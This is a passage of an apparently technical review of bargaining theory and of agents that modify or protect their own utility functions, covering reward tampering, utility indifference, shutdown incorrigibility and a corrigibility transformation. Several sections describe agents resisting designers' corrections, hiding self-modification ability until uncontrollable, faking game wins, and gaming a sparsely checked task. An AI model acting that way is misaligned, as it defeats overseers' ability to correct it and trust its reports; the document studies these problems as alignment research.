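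Kalai and Kalai split the game into a part where the vendors' interests coincide and a part where they are opposed. This gives the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(u_1 + u_2)\ \pm\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{val}(u_1 - u_2)$$

The first term is half the largest joint payoff, here $340. In the second term, val is the value of a zero-sum game in which the first vendor tries to maximize the difference in profits and the second tries to minimize it. Both go to the beach in that game, and the difference is $200, so the second term is $100. The first vendor therefore gets 340 + 100 = $440 and the second gets 340 − 100 = $240. To reach this split, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays the second $160.

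The competition point is the pair of payoffs that the parties would get by playing their best strategies in the zero-sum game, here $300 and $100. The CoCo value uses the competition point as the disagreement point and splits the extra $280 equally. When payments are possible, the Nash solution gives the same result. If the vendors could make agreements but not payments, the Nash solution would have them take turns at the beach, with expected payoffs of $420 and $140.

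Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote Harsanyi and Selten's distinction between variable and fixed threats. Threats are variable if each party can commit to a way of retaliating, and fixed if the situation determines what happens without an agreement. The competition point assumes variable threats. If threats are fixed, a natural alternative is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither party would gain by changing its strategy alone. The two points are the same for the vendors, so they don't need to choose between them.

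### Changing one's preferences before a game of Chicken

Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, argues for replacing the competition point with an equilibrium. A reader replied that this would give agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, to bring the equilibrium closer to the competition point. The reader added that this objection isn't very strong because, as far as they knew, the scheme fails to reward honest reporting anyway.

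The game of Chicken is a convenient test. Two drivers, row and column, head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. They can also make agreements and pay each other.

| Payoffs (row, column) | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row dares | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In some equilibria one driver dares and the other swerves, and in a mixed equilibrium each swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of 2. If the mixed equilibrium is the disagreement point, the drivers agree to swerve and split the surplus of 6 − 4 = 2 equally, so each gets 3. The competition point is a crash, because each driver dares to protect its relative position. If that is the disagreement point, they split a surplus of 6 and again get 3 each.

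Suppose row can first alter itself so that swerving lowers its payoff by 2. Row's best choice is then to dare whatever column does, and column's best reply is to swerve, so the only equilibrium gives row 4 and column 1. No agreement offers a larger total under the altered utilities, so row ends up with 4. With the competition point, both drivers still threaten to dare, which would give each of them 0. The largest joint payoff is now 5, so row dares while column swerves, and row transfers 1.5 to column. Each ends up with 2.5, which is half a unit less than row would have had without altering itself.

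This fits the reader's argument. The alteration makes row willing to dare if talks fail, but the competition point already assumes it would, so row gains no leverage. Row does gain leverage, even under the competition point, if it makes itself value a crash at 2 instead of 0. The only equilibrium is again (4, 1). If that is the disagreement point, the drivers gain one unit in total by both swerving and split it, so row gets 4.5. The competition point is still a crash, now worth 2 to row and 0 to column. If that is the disagreement point, the drivers split a surplus of 4, so row gets 4.

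The competition point removes row's incentive to make the first change and reduces its incentive to make the second, but both effects depend on the size of the changes. The table gives row's final payoff in terms of its original utilities, because row would use these to decide whether to alter itself.

| Row's alteration | Equilibrium fallback | Competition point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Dislikes swerving by 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
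| Dislikes swerving by 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Values a crash at 0.5 | 2.83 | 3.25 |
| Values a crash at 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Values a crash at 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A slight dislike of swerving benefits row under the competition point because the drivers still agree to swerve and column compensates row for half of its dislike. The same alteration hurts row under the equilibrium fallback because column dares more often in the new mixed equilibrium, which lowers row's disagreement payoff from 2 to 1. The figures for small alterations assume that the drivers keep using a mixed equilibrium, although other equilibria still exist.

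If row values a crash at 3, it gains just as much under either rule. Row shouldn't raise that value much further, because above 6 the crash has the largest joint payoff and the drivers agree to crash. The reader's claim is therefore right about some changes of preference and wrong about others, and row's original preferences aren't the best ones for it to bargain with under either disagreement point.

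### Inventing threats

Diffractor's main objection to the competition point is that it encourages agents to invent nasty things to do to each other. Suppose you discover an action that costs you nothing and that someone else would pay $1,000 to avoid. The largest joint payoff doesn't change, but the zero-sum game is now worth $1,000 to you, so under the CoCo value you receive $500 without having to carry out the threat.

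An agent would find it worthwhile to spend up to $500 on such a discovery, even though the spending makes the two parties poorer as a group. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos model this kind of waste as investment in "guns", which may improve an agent's threat payoff but leaves less to share. Their model makes it possible to rank bargaining solutions by efficiency.

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions:

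- The parties get the largest possible total.
- A party whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome ends up with more.
- Adding a constant to a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- A new action that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones makes no difference.
- A new action never lowers the value of the party that gains it.

Diffractor rejects the last of these. In Chicken, if the row player's car has no steering wheel, row can only dare, so column swerves and row gets 4 with an equilibrium fallback. Giving row a steering wheel reduces this to 3, because column can now demand that row swerve too. With the competition point, the steering wheel raises row's payoff from 2.5 to 3. The figures are the same for the row player who dislikes swerving by 2, because that player will never swerve without an agreement either.

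The proof that the CoCo value is unique starts with a party that can only carry out its best threat. According to the proof, any sensible opponent would settle with such a party for the CoCo value, and the party can't do worse once it regains its other options. Diffractor accepts that you might pay someone whom nature had locked into harming you, but denies that this is a reason to pay someone who has other options. An opponent chooses the harmful fallback only because it expects you to give in, and if talks sometimes failed, it would come to regret that choice.

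The reader who defended the competition point thought this argument conflicted with updateless choice, because the argument depends on what an opponent would want to do after bargaining fails. A row player with a steering wheel can still adopt a policy of daring whenever bargaining fails, so it can be in the same position as one without a steering wheel.

However, column can also adopt a policy, such as never paying anyone who threatens it. Such a policy protected the trading agent from the researcher's virus. Updateless choice makes both threats and refusals more credible, so we can't conclude from this that row's threat should set the terms.

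### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor's own suggestion is to use a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal assigns each party an action, and neither would gain by deviating if it expects the other to comply. In Chicken, a coin flip could determine which driver swerves. The driver assigned to swerve expects the other to dare, so it gets 1 by swerving and would get 0 by daring. The other driver gets 4 by daring and would get 3 by swerving. Each driver's expected payoff is 2.5, and after bargaining they both get 3.

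Diffractor thinks it is reasonable to let bargaining parties coordinate their fallback, since parties that can bargain can already coordinate their actions. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one. Most importantly, if talks fail, each party will find that the other's best move is to carry out its part of the fallback.

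Diffractor points out that this leaves many possible fallbacks. "Row always dares and column always swerves" is also a correlated equilibrium in Chicken, and bargaining from there gives row 4.5 and column 1.5. The reverse gives row 1.5, and mixtures of the two give everything in between. The drivers therefore have to agree on a fallback before they can bargain, and they disagree about that as much as about the original question. Another reader suggested bargaining over the fallback, and then over the fallback for that bargain, in the hope that less would be at stake each time.

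Diffractor also leaves open how to extend the proposal to more than two parties. The usual way to divide a total among several parties is the Shapley value, in which each party gets the average amount it adds when the parties join a group one at a time in random order. Calculating this requires knowing what each possible group could achieve by itself, which depends on whether everyone else is working together, fighting or acting separately.

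Treutlein gives an example where this causes trouble even though the Nash equilibrium is unique. When three players each pursue their own goals, they get 5, 5 and 15. The first two can instead pursue a shared goal, which gives them 8 each but leaves the third with 5. If the equilibrium is the disagreement point, the third player must get at least 15. But no agreement can give it 15 and also give the others the 8 each they can get without it, so two of the players will always prefer to leave.

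He suggests a disagreement point that gives each player the best it can secure when the others form whatever alliances suit them but make no threats. In this example, each player gets 5 at that point. The Nash solution then gives the players 7, 7 and 11, so the first two would still rather leave and take 8 each. An agent whose values change twice has three selves, so it might face the same problem.

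The competition point has its own problem: Treutlein shows that bargaining from a threat point can leave a party worse off than at a Nash equilibrium. The row player that dislikes swerving by 2 would get 4 at the equilibrium without any agreement, but only 2.5 by bargaining. It has reason to bargain only if it believes that the column player would really rather crash than swerve.

### Using what actually happens when talks fail

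The disagreement point could instead be whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. The same page of comments includes this proposal, with the argument that a realistic disagreement point makes the agreement more likely to be better than no agreement. But if the parties always agree, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise, so the proposal assumes that talks sometimes fail and takes the disagreement point from those occasions.

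The parties might then change their behaviour on those occasions to influence later bargains. Suppose the drivers play many times, talks fail one time in ten, and row always dares when they do. If column swerves, the observed disagreement point is (4, 1), so column gets 1 when talks fail and 1.5 when they succeed, for an average of 1.45. If column dares too, the disagreement point is (0, 0), so column gets 0 when talks fail and 3 when they succeed, for an average of 2.7.

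With these payoffs, row and column should therefore both dare whenever talks fail less than 60% of the time. The drivers' observed behaviour then reproduces the competition point, even though neither set out to use it. Measuring what happens when talks fail gives a disagreement point different from the competition point only if the parties don't know what the measurements are for, or don't care about future bargains.

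### Lying about one's utility function

Every rule so far assumes that the parties know each other's utilities. Kalai and Kalai extend the CoCo value to parties with private information, but only about things that can be checked after the game, such as the weather or the state of the market. They exclude information that can't be checked, such as a person's satisfaction from owning a work of art. A changed utility function is private information of this kind.

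*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows how much a liar can gain. Suppose Ann and Ben can make one of three deals, and each gets 0 if they make none.

| Deal | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 |
| Q | 5 | 5 |
| R | 8 | 1 |

If both are honest, the Nash solution is Q. But if Ann knows Ben's utilities, she can claim that P and Q are each worth −50 to her. R then seems to be the only deal that is better than nothing for both of them, so it becomes the solution. Ann gets 8, while Ben gets 1 and may think he has done reasonably well. Ann has to exaggerate a lot to get R for certain. If she had claimed that P and Q were each worth only −1, the solution would have been a lottery that gave P about 37% of the time.

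Armstrong proves that either party can do this for any deal that is better than the disagreement point for both. The proof uses Ann's method of declaring every other deal so bad that it is excluded. The disagreement point doesn't change, so basing it on something other than the parties' reports, such as what really happens when talks fail, doesn't help. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is meant to be fair by giving each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, is equally vulnerable.

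In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extends this to all bargaining solutions. A partner who knows your utilities can get any outcome that the solution would pick for you and some possible partner, by claiming to have that possible partner's utility function. Your choice of solution therefore only determines which outcomes a lying partner can choose from.

This doesn't always give the parties a reason to lie. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben chooses the deal, neither gains by lying, because the winner already gets their favourite deal. On average, Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 4.5, so this is worse for Ben than Q and no better for Ann. Armstrong thinks that variants of this "random dictator" are the only bargaining solutions where lying never helps, and that they give up much of what the parties could have gained by trading.

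If Ann and Ben both lie in this way, every deal seems bad for at least one of them, and they usually end up with nothing. Gómez (2003) finds in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* that parties do better when they can lie about less. In his model, everyone knows how the two parties rank the possible shares, but the parties can misreport their attitudes to risk. The Nash solution gives a larger share to a party that minds risk less.

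In one of his examples, the more risk-averse party would get a third of the goods if both parties were honest. If the parties can claim only to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, this party pretends to be risk-neutral and gets half. If they can also claim to enjoy risk, there are many equilibria, in which this party gets between a quarter and a half. None of these outcomes wastes anything, but a party that can credibly commit to its report first can choose the one it prefers.

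Armstrong lists several partial defences. You can hide your own utilities, use only solutions that are hard to exploit, or deal with many parties at once so that no single lie works on all of them. You can also inspect your partner's code, history or reactions to find out what it really values. This last defence would catch Ann if she were lying. But if she had changed her utility function so that P and Q really were worth −50 to her, she would get the same deal as if she had lied successfully, and inspecting her current values would confirm her claims.

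### Bargaining with the original utility function

One participant in an online discussion of bargaining proposed that you should bargain with an agent that has changed its utility function as if it still had its original one, and with an agent that someone has created as if it had its creator's utility function.

In Chicken, this means column ignores row's changes to its utility function. Under the original utilities, both disagreement points lead to an agreement to swerve, with no payments, so row gets 3 even if it comes to dislike swerving or enjoy crashes.

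Column has to be willing to enforce this rule. If row changes its utilities so that swerving is worth 2 less to it, it would rather dare while column swerves than accept the agreement. If column does swerve, it gets 1 and row gets 4, so the rule has failed. If column instead dares unless row agrees, row has to choose between a crash, worth 0, and the agreement, worth 3 − 2 = 1 by its new utilities, so it accepts. A row that valued a crash at more than 3 would choose to crash. Column would then lose the 3 units it gets from the agreement, but row would also end up with 0 by its original utilities, so it would have no reason to alter itself in this way.

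If row has already altered itself and won't back down, column would do better to swerve. The rule therefore suits an updateless column, which refuses to swerve because a policy of refusing discourages row from altering itself. The discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes agents like this, which would move out of the way of an ordinary boulder but not of an agent that had turned itself into a boulder because it expected them to move.

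Column can follow the rule only if it knows that row has changed and what row's utilities were before. If column can't always tell, row still has some incentive to alter itself. Suppose column detects the alteration 80% of the time and otherwise bargains with row's new utilities from the equilibrium fallback. Row can then expect 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 3.3 by making itself value a crash at 2, which is still more than 3. To deter row, column would have to punish the alterations it detects by leaving row with no more than about 2.6.

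Column also needs to know why row's utility function changed. Suppose row came to hate swerving because of an accident. Under the rule, row has to swerve without compensation and gets only 1 by its current utilities, while column gets 3. Column could make an exception for innocent changes, but then it has to judge row's motives, and row has a reason to disguise them. If row's values developed gradually, there may also be no obvious original utility function to use.

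The participant who proposed the rule thought bargaining could go well if agents could see each other's histories. Seeing those histories is a demanding condition, because a record of an agent's past choices may not reveal whether it changed its values on purpose. The participant also considered uncertainty about how an agent's values had been modified an important open problem.

### Bargaining between the selves of one person

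*Multiself Bargaining* (Henkel, 2021) models conflict within one person as bargaining between two selves that get the same utility from each moment but discount the future differently. If they don't agree, they enter a Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning typically depends on its share of the total effort, and the winner chooses what the person does. The selves reach the Nash bargaining solution, with the outcome of this contest as the disagreement point.

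The model can produce several patterns that economists observe in people. The person is less impatient about delays that are further off, and changes their mind gradually as a reward approaches instead of at a single point. Adding an option can also change which existing option the person chooses. This might happen because the new option changes what one self would do if it won the contest, and so moves the disagreement point.

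We can adapt this to the A/B agent by pretending that both of its selves are present at once. We assume that each unit of effort reduces a self's utility by one unit, and that its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The earlier self gains 6 by getting A instead of B, and the later self gains 5 by getting B instead of A. In equilibrium, they exert about 1.5 and 1.2 units of effort, and the earlier self wins with probability 6/11, or about 55%. After subtracting the effort, the earlier self's expected utility is about 5.8 and the later self's is about 4.0. With these payoffs as the disagreement point, they agree on a lottery with the same 55% chance of A. Since this avoids the effort, their expected utilities rise to about 7.3 and 5.3.

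The contest lets us compare the selves by how much effort each is willing to make, whereas their preferences between A and B give no basis for comparison. But it also gives them an incentive to change their own utilities. If the earlier self made itself care twice as much about getting A, the chance of A would rise to 12/17, or about 71%, and its expected utility, measured by its original utilities, would be 8.2.

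The A/B agent's earlier and later selves are not present at the same time. At time 1, the earlier self can't put effort into a contest, and its influence depends on what it did at time 0. If the two selves could bargain at time 0, the threat of C would get the earlier self a 77% chance of A, and the device would get it A for certain. But if the earlier self has left the choice open, the later self can take B at time 1. The disagreement point is then B, so the later self has no reason to accept any lottery.

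The original-utility rule doesn't produce a compromise between the selves either. The later self is the altered agent, so a strict version of the rule would have the earlier self bargain with it as if it still valued A at 10 and B at 4. Both selves would then prefer A, so they would have nothing to bargain over and the agent would plan to take A.

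## Checking whether the agent gains by changing or protecting its own utility function

In the game of Chicken, the row player changed its utility function to get a better deal from the column player. An agent with nobody to bargain with may also have a reason to change its utility function, or to stop it from changing. It can check by comparing the expected values of allowing the change, blocking it and causing it. The result depends on which utility function it uses for the comparison.

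The A/B agent will take A if its utilities for A and B stay at 10 and 4, and B if they change to 3 and 8. By its earlier utilities, it loses 10 − 4 = 6 units if the change happens, so it will give up as many as 6 to prevent a change that would otherwise be certain. If someone offers it exactly 6 units to let the change happen, it is indifferent, because 4 + 6 = 10. If they offer more, it will seek the change. When the change has only a 50% chance of happening, allowing that chance is worth (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, so the agent will give up as many as 3 units to remove the chance and will create it only in return for more than 3.

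| Utilities used for the comparison | A, without the change | B, after the change | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Later | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| Whichever the agent has at the time | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The figure of 6 assumes the agent has no other way to bind its later choice. If it can buy the device that forces it to take A, it can get 9 even if its utilities change, so it will pay at most 1 to prevent the change. If its only fallback is the safe option C, it will pay at most 4. A resolute agent that is sure to take A anyway will pay nothing.

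The agent also has no reason to prevent a change that would not affect its choices. If its utility for B rose from 4 to 9, it would still take A and lose nothing. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports this behaviour in a simulated agent that makes petrol cars and could change its own reward for making electric ones. The simulated agent is indifferent to raising that reward from 1 to any value below 2, because it would still make petrol cars. It avoids raising the reward to exactly 2, because it might then switch to electric cars.

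### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove what three kinds of agent will do if they can rewrite themselves. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function it will have at the next step. Every agent picks the action with the highest value of

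$$E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step *k*, *u* gives each step a utility between 0 and 1, and γ is a constant discount factor. The agents differ in which *u* they put into the sum and in how they predict their own later actions.

| Agent | Utility function in the sum | Later actions it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
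| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each later step | Those of its present policy | It is optimal to adopt a utility function that gives everything the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Those of its present policy | Every self-modification looks equally good, so it may make any of them |
| Realistic | Its present one | Those of the policy it will really have | Every policy it adopts acts optimally by its original utility function |

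Suppose the A/B agent can choose its own later utility function, and that 20 is the highest utility it can give to anything.

| Later utility function | Value to a hedonistic agent | Value to an ignorant agent | Value to a realistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10 and 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Change to 3 and 8 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Give both options 20 | 20 | 10 | 4 to 10 |

The last figure depends on what the later self does when indifferent between A and B. If the later self is sure to pick A, the rewrite does no harm, and a realistic agent may make that change.

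The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent adopted a policy that would act suboptimally, by the agent's original utilities, after some observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so this policy would have a lower expected utility than the agent's existing policy. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach, and the new policy may act badly in others.

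*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues later showed that a realistic agent stays safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. An ignorant agent does not, because it sees no difference in value between leaving itself unchanged and making any rewrite, even one that damages its own circuits.

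The difference between hedonistic and realistic agents can be seen in an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it change its utility function to one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and stops caring about chess. A realistic agent doesn't, because its later self would win fewer games. However, the theorem doesn't rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

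Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, and they admit that this makes the realistic agent's success nearly tautological. Their theorem also assumes that the agent's self-modifications don't affect what it observes, so it doesn't apply to Chicken, where the column player reacts to the row player's new utilities. The theorem covers only changes that the agent makes itself.

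*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers changes that people make to an agent's reward function. It finds that if the agent foresees such changes and judges them by its current reward function, its only possible instrumental goal for that function is to preserve it. This assumes that the function is private, depends only on the state of the world and carries no information. In one example, an agent that gathers rocks avoids its user because the user might change what it is rewarded for.

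Preserving the original utility function is a drawback if the function contains a mistake, because the agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

### Agents that must rewrite themselves to stay consistent

All three agents discount the future at a constant rate. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that theorists shouldn't assume an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do the same. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and picks the one it ranks highest. An agent can do this at every moment and still disagree with its later self, just as two rational people can disagree. Paul Samuelson, who introduced constant-rate discounting, stressed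 that its assumptions were arbitrary. Since most other ways of discounting make preferences inconsistent over time, Miller and Yampolskiy think that an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly have inconsistent preferences. An AGI that copied human preferences could have them too.

One example is a hyperbolic discounter that, on Monday, assigns a value of 8 to receiving 16 on Tuesday and a value of 10 to receiving 30 on Wednesday. It plans to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16, which is worth 2 units less by Monday's values.

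The agent can prevent this by rewriting its formula on Monday to divide each reward by 1 + *t* + *m* instead of 1 + *t*, where *t* is the delay in days and *m* is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday, *m* is 1, so the agent compares 16/2 = 8 with 30/3 = 10 and waits. It would give up as much as 2 units for this rewrite. Unlike the A/B agent, which keeps its preferences by protecting its utility function, this agent has to change its utility function to keep its preferences.

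Miller and Yampolskiy think such an agent must object to its later self's choices, because if it were content with them, its present preferences would already match its later ones. This doesn't follow if the agent cares about more than rewards. An agent that values letting its later self decide can dislike that self's choices without wanting to interfere.

They also give six reasons why an agent might not make the rewrite, at least at first:

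- Its creators may have made the rewrite impossible.
- It may dislike changing itself.
- It may have other ways to bind its later self.
- It may want to hide its ability to rewrite itself until people can no longer control it.
- It may have more urgent things to do.
- It may lack a reliable measure of *m*, because time passes at different rates for clocks that move at different speeds or sit in different gravitational fields.

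An agent can also bind its later self by making it less intelligent or less well informed. The later self might then follow the old plan because its predecessor was better at making decisions. This works only if the two selves want similar things and the earlier one can foresee most of the situations the later one will face.

This is a reason to expect inconsistent agents, but Miller and Yampolskiy still urge programmers to choose consistent preferences if they can, because an agent that disagrees with its later self is harder to align with anyone else.

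### When an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself

An agent can also want to rewrite its policy even when its utilities are stable. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that will refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads can expect to gain $45 by rewriting itself beforehand so that it pays. An updateless agent would pay without the rewrite. Demski and colleagues turn this idea into theorems about "tiling". A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles.

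In their formalism, a self-modifying action fixes particular entries in the agent's policy. For any policy π, they define an effective policy, eff(π), which behaves the same outwardly but contains no self-modification. If π has a robot solder its own circuits so that it will later press a green button, eff(π) has the robot pretend to solder and then press the button anyway. They then assume policy fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, so an agent's expected utility can depend on what it does but not on how it thinks.

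It follows that UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification:

1. Take any self-modifying policy $\pi_m$.
2. Its effective policy contains no self-modification, so taking the effective policy again changes nothing: eff(eff($\pi_m$)) = eff($\pi_m$).
3. The policies $\pi_m$ and eff($\pi_m$) therefore have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness

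$$E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_m) = E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_m))$$

4. So for every self-modifying policy, there is one without self-modification that is just as good.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles everything in a single calculation, so the agent has no later decision to trust. They would like a result for agents that, like any realistic agent, can't predict exactly what they will do later.

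UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is closer to this, but it can have a reason to modify itself. In the two-button problem, if the agent is sure its other press will be red, it presses red and gets $5. If it could press green now and rewire itself to press green next time, it would get $10, so it would strictly prefer to rewire itself.

The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore needs a second assumption, policy coordination. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy, considered on its own, must also look at least as good as the action the agent takes. The button agent violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green once looks worse than pressing red.

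With both assumptions, the result follows by contradiction. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action. By fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual one. The corresponding action in the effective policy involves no self-modification, and by coordination it must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

Demski and colleagues call the coordination assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. They also prove a version in which the agent knows only that it will follow UDT 1.0, not which actions it will take. But that version limits each self-modification to a single entry in the policy. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choices as accurately as if it knew what they were, which is like knowing how good your next chess move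 will be before you have found it. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

Every formula in these proofs has the same prior *p* and the same utility function *u*. The theorems therefore cover an agent that could rewrite itself but whose values don't change in any other way. Suppose someone will persuade the A/B agent before time 1 to prefer B, and it will then choose by its new utilities. A policy of taking A at time 1 is worth only 4 to the earlier self, because the later self won't follow it. A policy of acting at time 0 to solder in the choice of A is worth 10. These two policies have the same effective policy but different expected utilities, so policy fairness fails, and the agent gains 6 units by modifying itself.

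### Compensating an agent for new values

Designers may want an agent that neither resists nor seeks a change to its values. An agent that is still learning its values can have a reason to do either, and Armstrong looks for ways to remove that reason. In his example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It believes there is a 50% chance that it ought to produce cakes and a 50% chance that it ought to produce deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is correct.

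If the agent judges its later actions by its present, evenly divided values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to either result with equal probability, so it is worth 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, which are worth more, so the agent doesn't ask. If it instead judges each result by the values it will have after hearing the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

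This doesn't help if the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. Armstrong rules this out with a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the probability the agent expects to later assign to each set of values being correct. An agent that knows it will be told "cake" must therefore already value only cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

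The condition must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise, the agent might avoid learning that the correct value is whichever one is harder to satisfy, even if this tells it nothing about whether that is cake or death. Armstrong isn't sure how to build an agent that meets the full condition, so he also proposes a cruder method based on compensation. When the agent's utility function changes from *u* to *v*, the designer replaces *u* with

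$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

The second term subtracts the agent's expected utility under its new utility function. The third adds the expected utility it would have had under its old function if the change had failed. The signal to change passes through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, which makes the possibility of failure well defined.

For the A/B agent, B is then worth 8 − 8 + 10 = 10 after the change, and A is worth 3 − 8 + 10 = 5. The later self takes B, so the agent expects 10 whether or not its utilities change and has no reason to cause or block the change. The correction is 2 units instead of 6 because the agent now counts B at 8 instead of 4. If the later utilities are doubled, B is still worth 16 − 16 + 10 = 10, so this method doesn't need a common scale for the two selves.

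Armstrong proves that an agent with this correction acts as a pure maximiser of *u* before the change and of *v* afterwards. It does this by planning as if the change will never happen, which makes it naive. If A needs one unit of preparation, the A/B agent prepares for A, because the compensation will then be based on 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 4. It then takes B, which wastes the preparation. Armstrong accepts that his agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this.

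*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same correction to a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. The robot is rewarded for both jobs, and humans check its wristband decisions 1% of the time. Without a correction, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This earns it 0.99 per guest on average, compared with about 0.50 if it judges guests by how old they look. The correction cancels what the robot would gain from the extra drinks, so it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

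An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the mechanism that changes its values. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an agent could delete the correction without changing its expected reward. They suggest making the correction more stable by subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward. With 1% less subtracted, the A/B agent would expect 10.08 after the change instead of 10, which gives it a slight reason to seek the change.

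The designer also has to calculate the compensation from what the agent expected before it entered a state where its utility function may change. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version for shutting down an AI system, in which the system receives what it would have expected once it had reached the state where someone can press the button, so it may still try to avoid that state. Suppose the A/B agent loses 3 units by entering a room where its values may change. If the compensation only makes up for what happens inside the room, the agent expects 7 units there instead of 10 and will give up as many as 3 units to stay out.

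### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to remove the incentive to resist without paying compensation when a change occurs. He calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid updates to that goal that arrive through designated channels. His method turns an existing goal into a corrigible one in three steps:

1. The designer lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend resources on preventing updates in other ways.
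2. For each action, the agent predicts how well it would do by its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates.
3. The agent receives this prediction as its reward for choosing the action, whether or not it refuses updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them.

In symbols, the new reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$R_C = Q_G(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{accept}]$$

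where $Q_G$ is the predicted long-run value by the original goal *G*, and the last factor is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. It still acts with the future in mind, because the prediction covers the future.

Suppose an update would change the A/B agent's utilities to 3 and 8, and the agent can spend one unit on blocking the channel. With δ = 0.1, its options are worth:

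| Option | By the original goal | By the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the channel open and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the channel open and accept | 4 | 10.1 |
| Block the channel and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Block the channel and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent would refuse the update, or block the channel if it couldn't refuse. Under the transformed goal, it would leave the channel open and accept the update. The agent then takes B, which is worth only 4 by its original utilities, but its reward doesn't depend on that value.

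Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent does as well by the original goal as it would have without the transformation. The original goal must place no value on which goal the agent has. The performance comparison also assumes that an action has the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has, which would again exclude Chicken. Every way of blocking the channel must also leave the agent worse off, or the agent may block it for no reason. Like the compensated agent, this one plans as if no update will take effect, so it would also waste a unit on preparing for A.

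An agent might also accept updates itself but create other agents that don't. Hudson extends the method to penalise this, but the extension requires a known list of actions that create such agents.

He tested the method in two simple grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that could shut it down on its way to a target. It was meant to accept shutdown from the designated tile and disable the other. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, an agent picked fruit and could receive an update telling it to pick only ripe fruit. Large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation, but sometimes led the agent to pass up ripe fruit to trigger an update.

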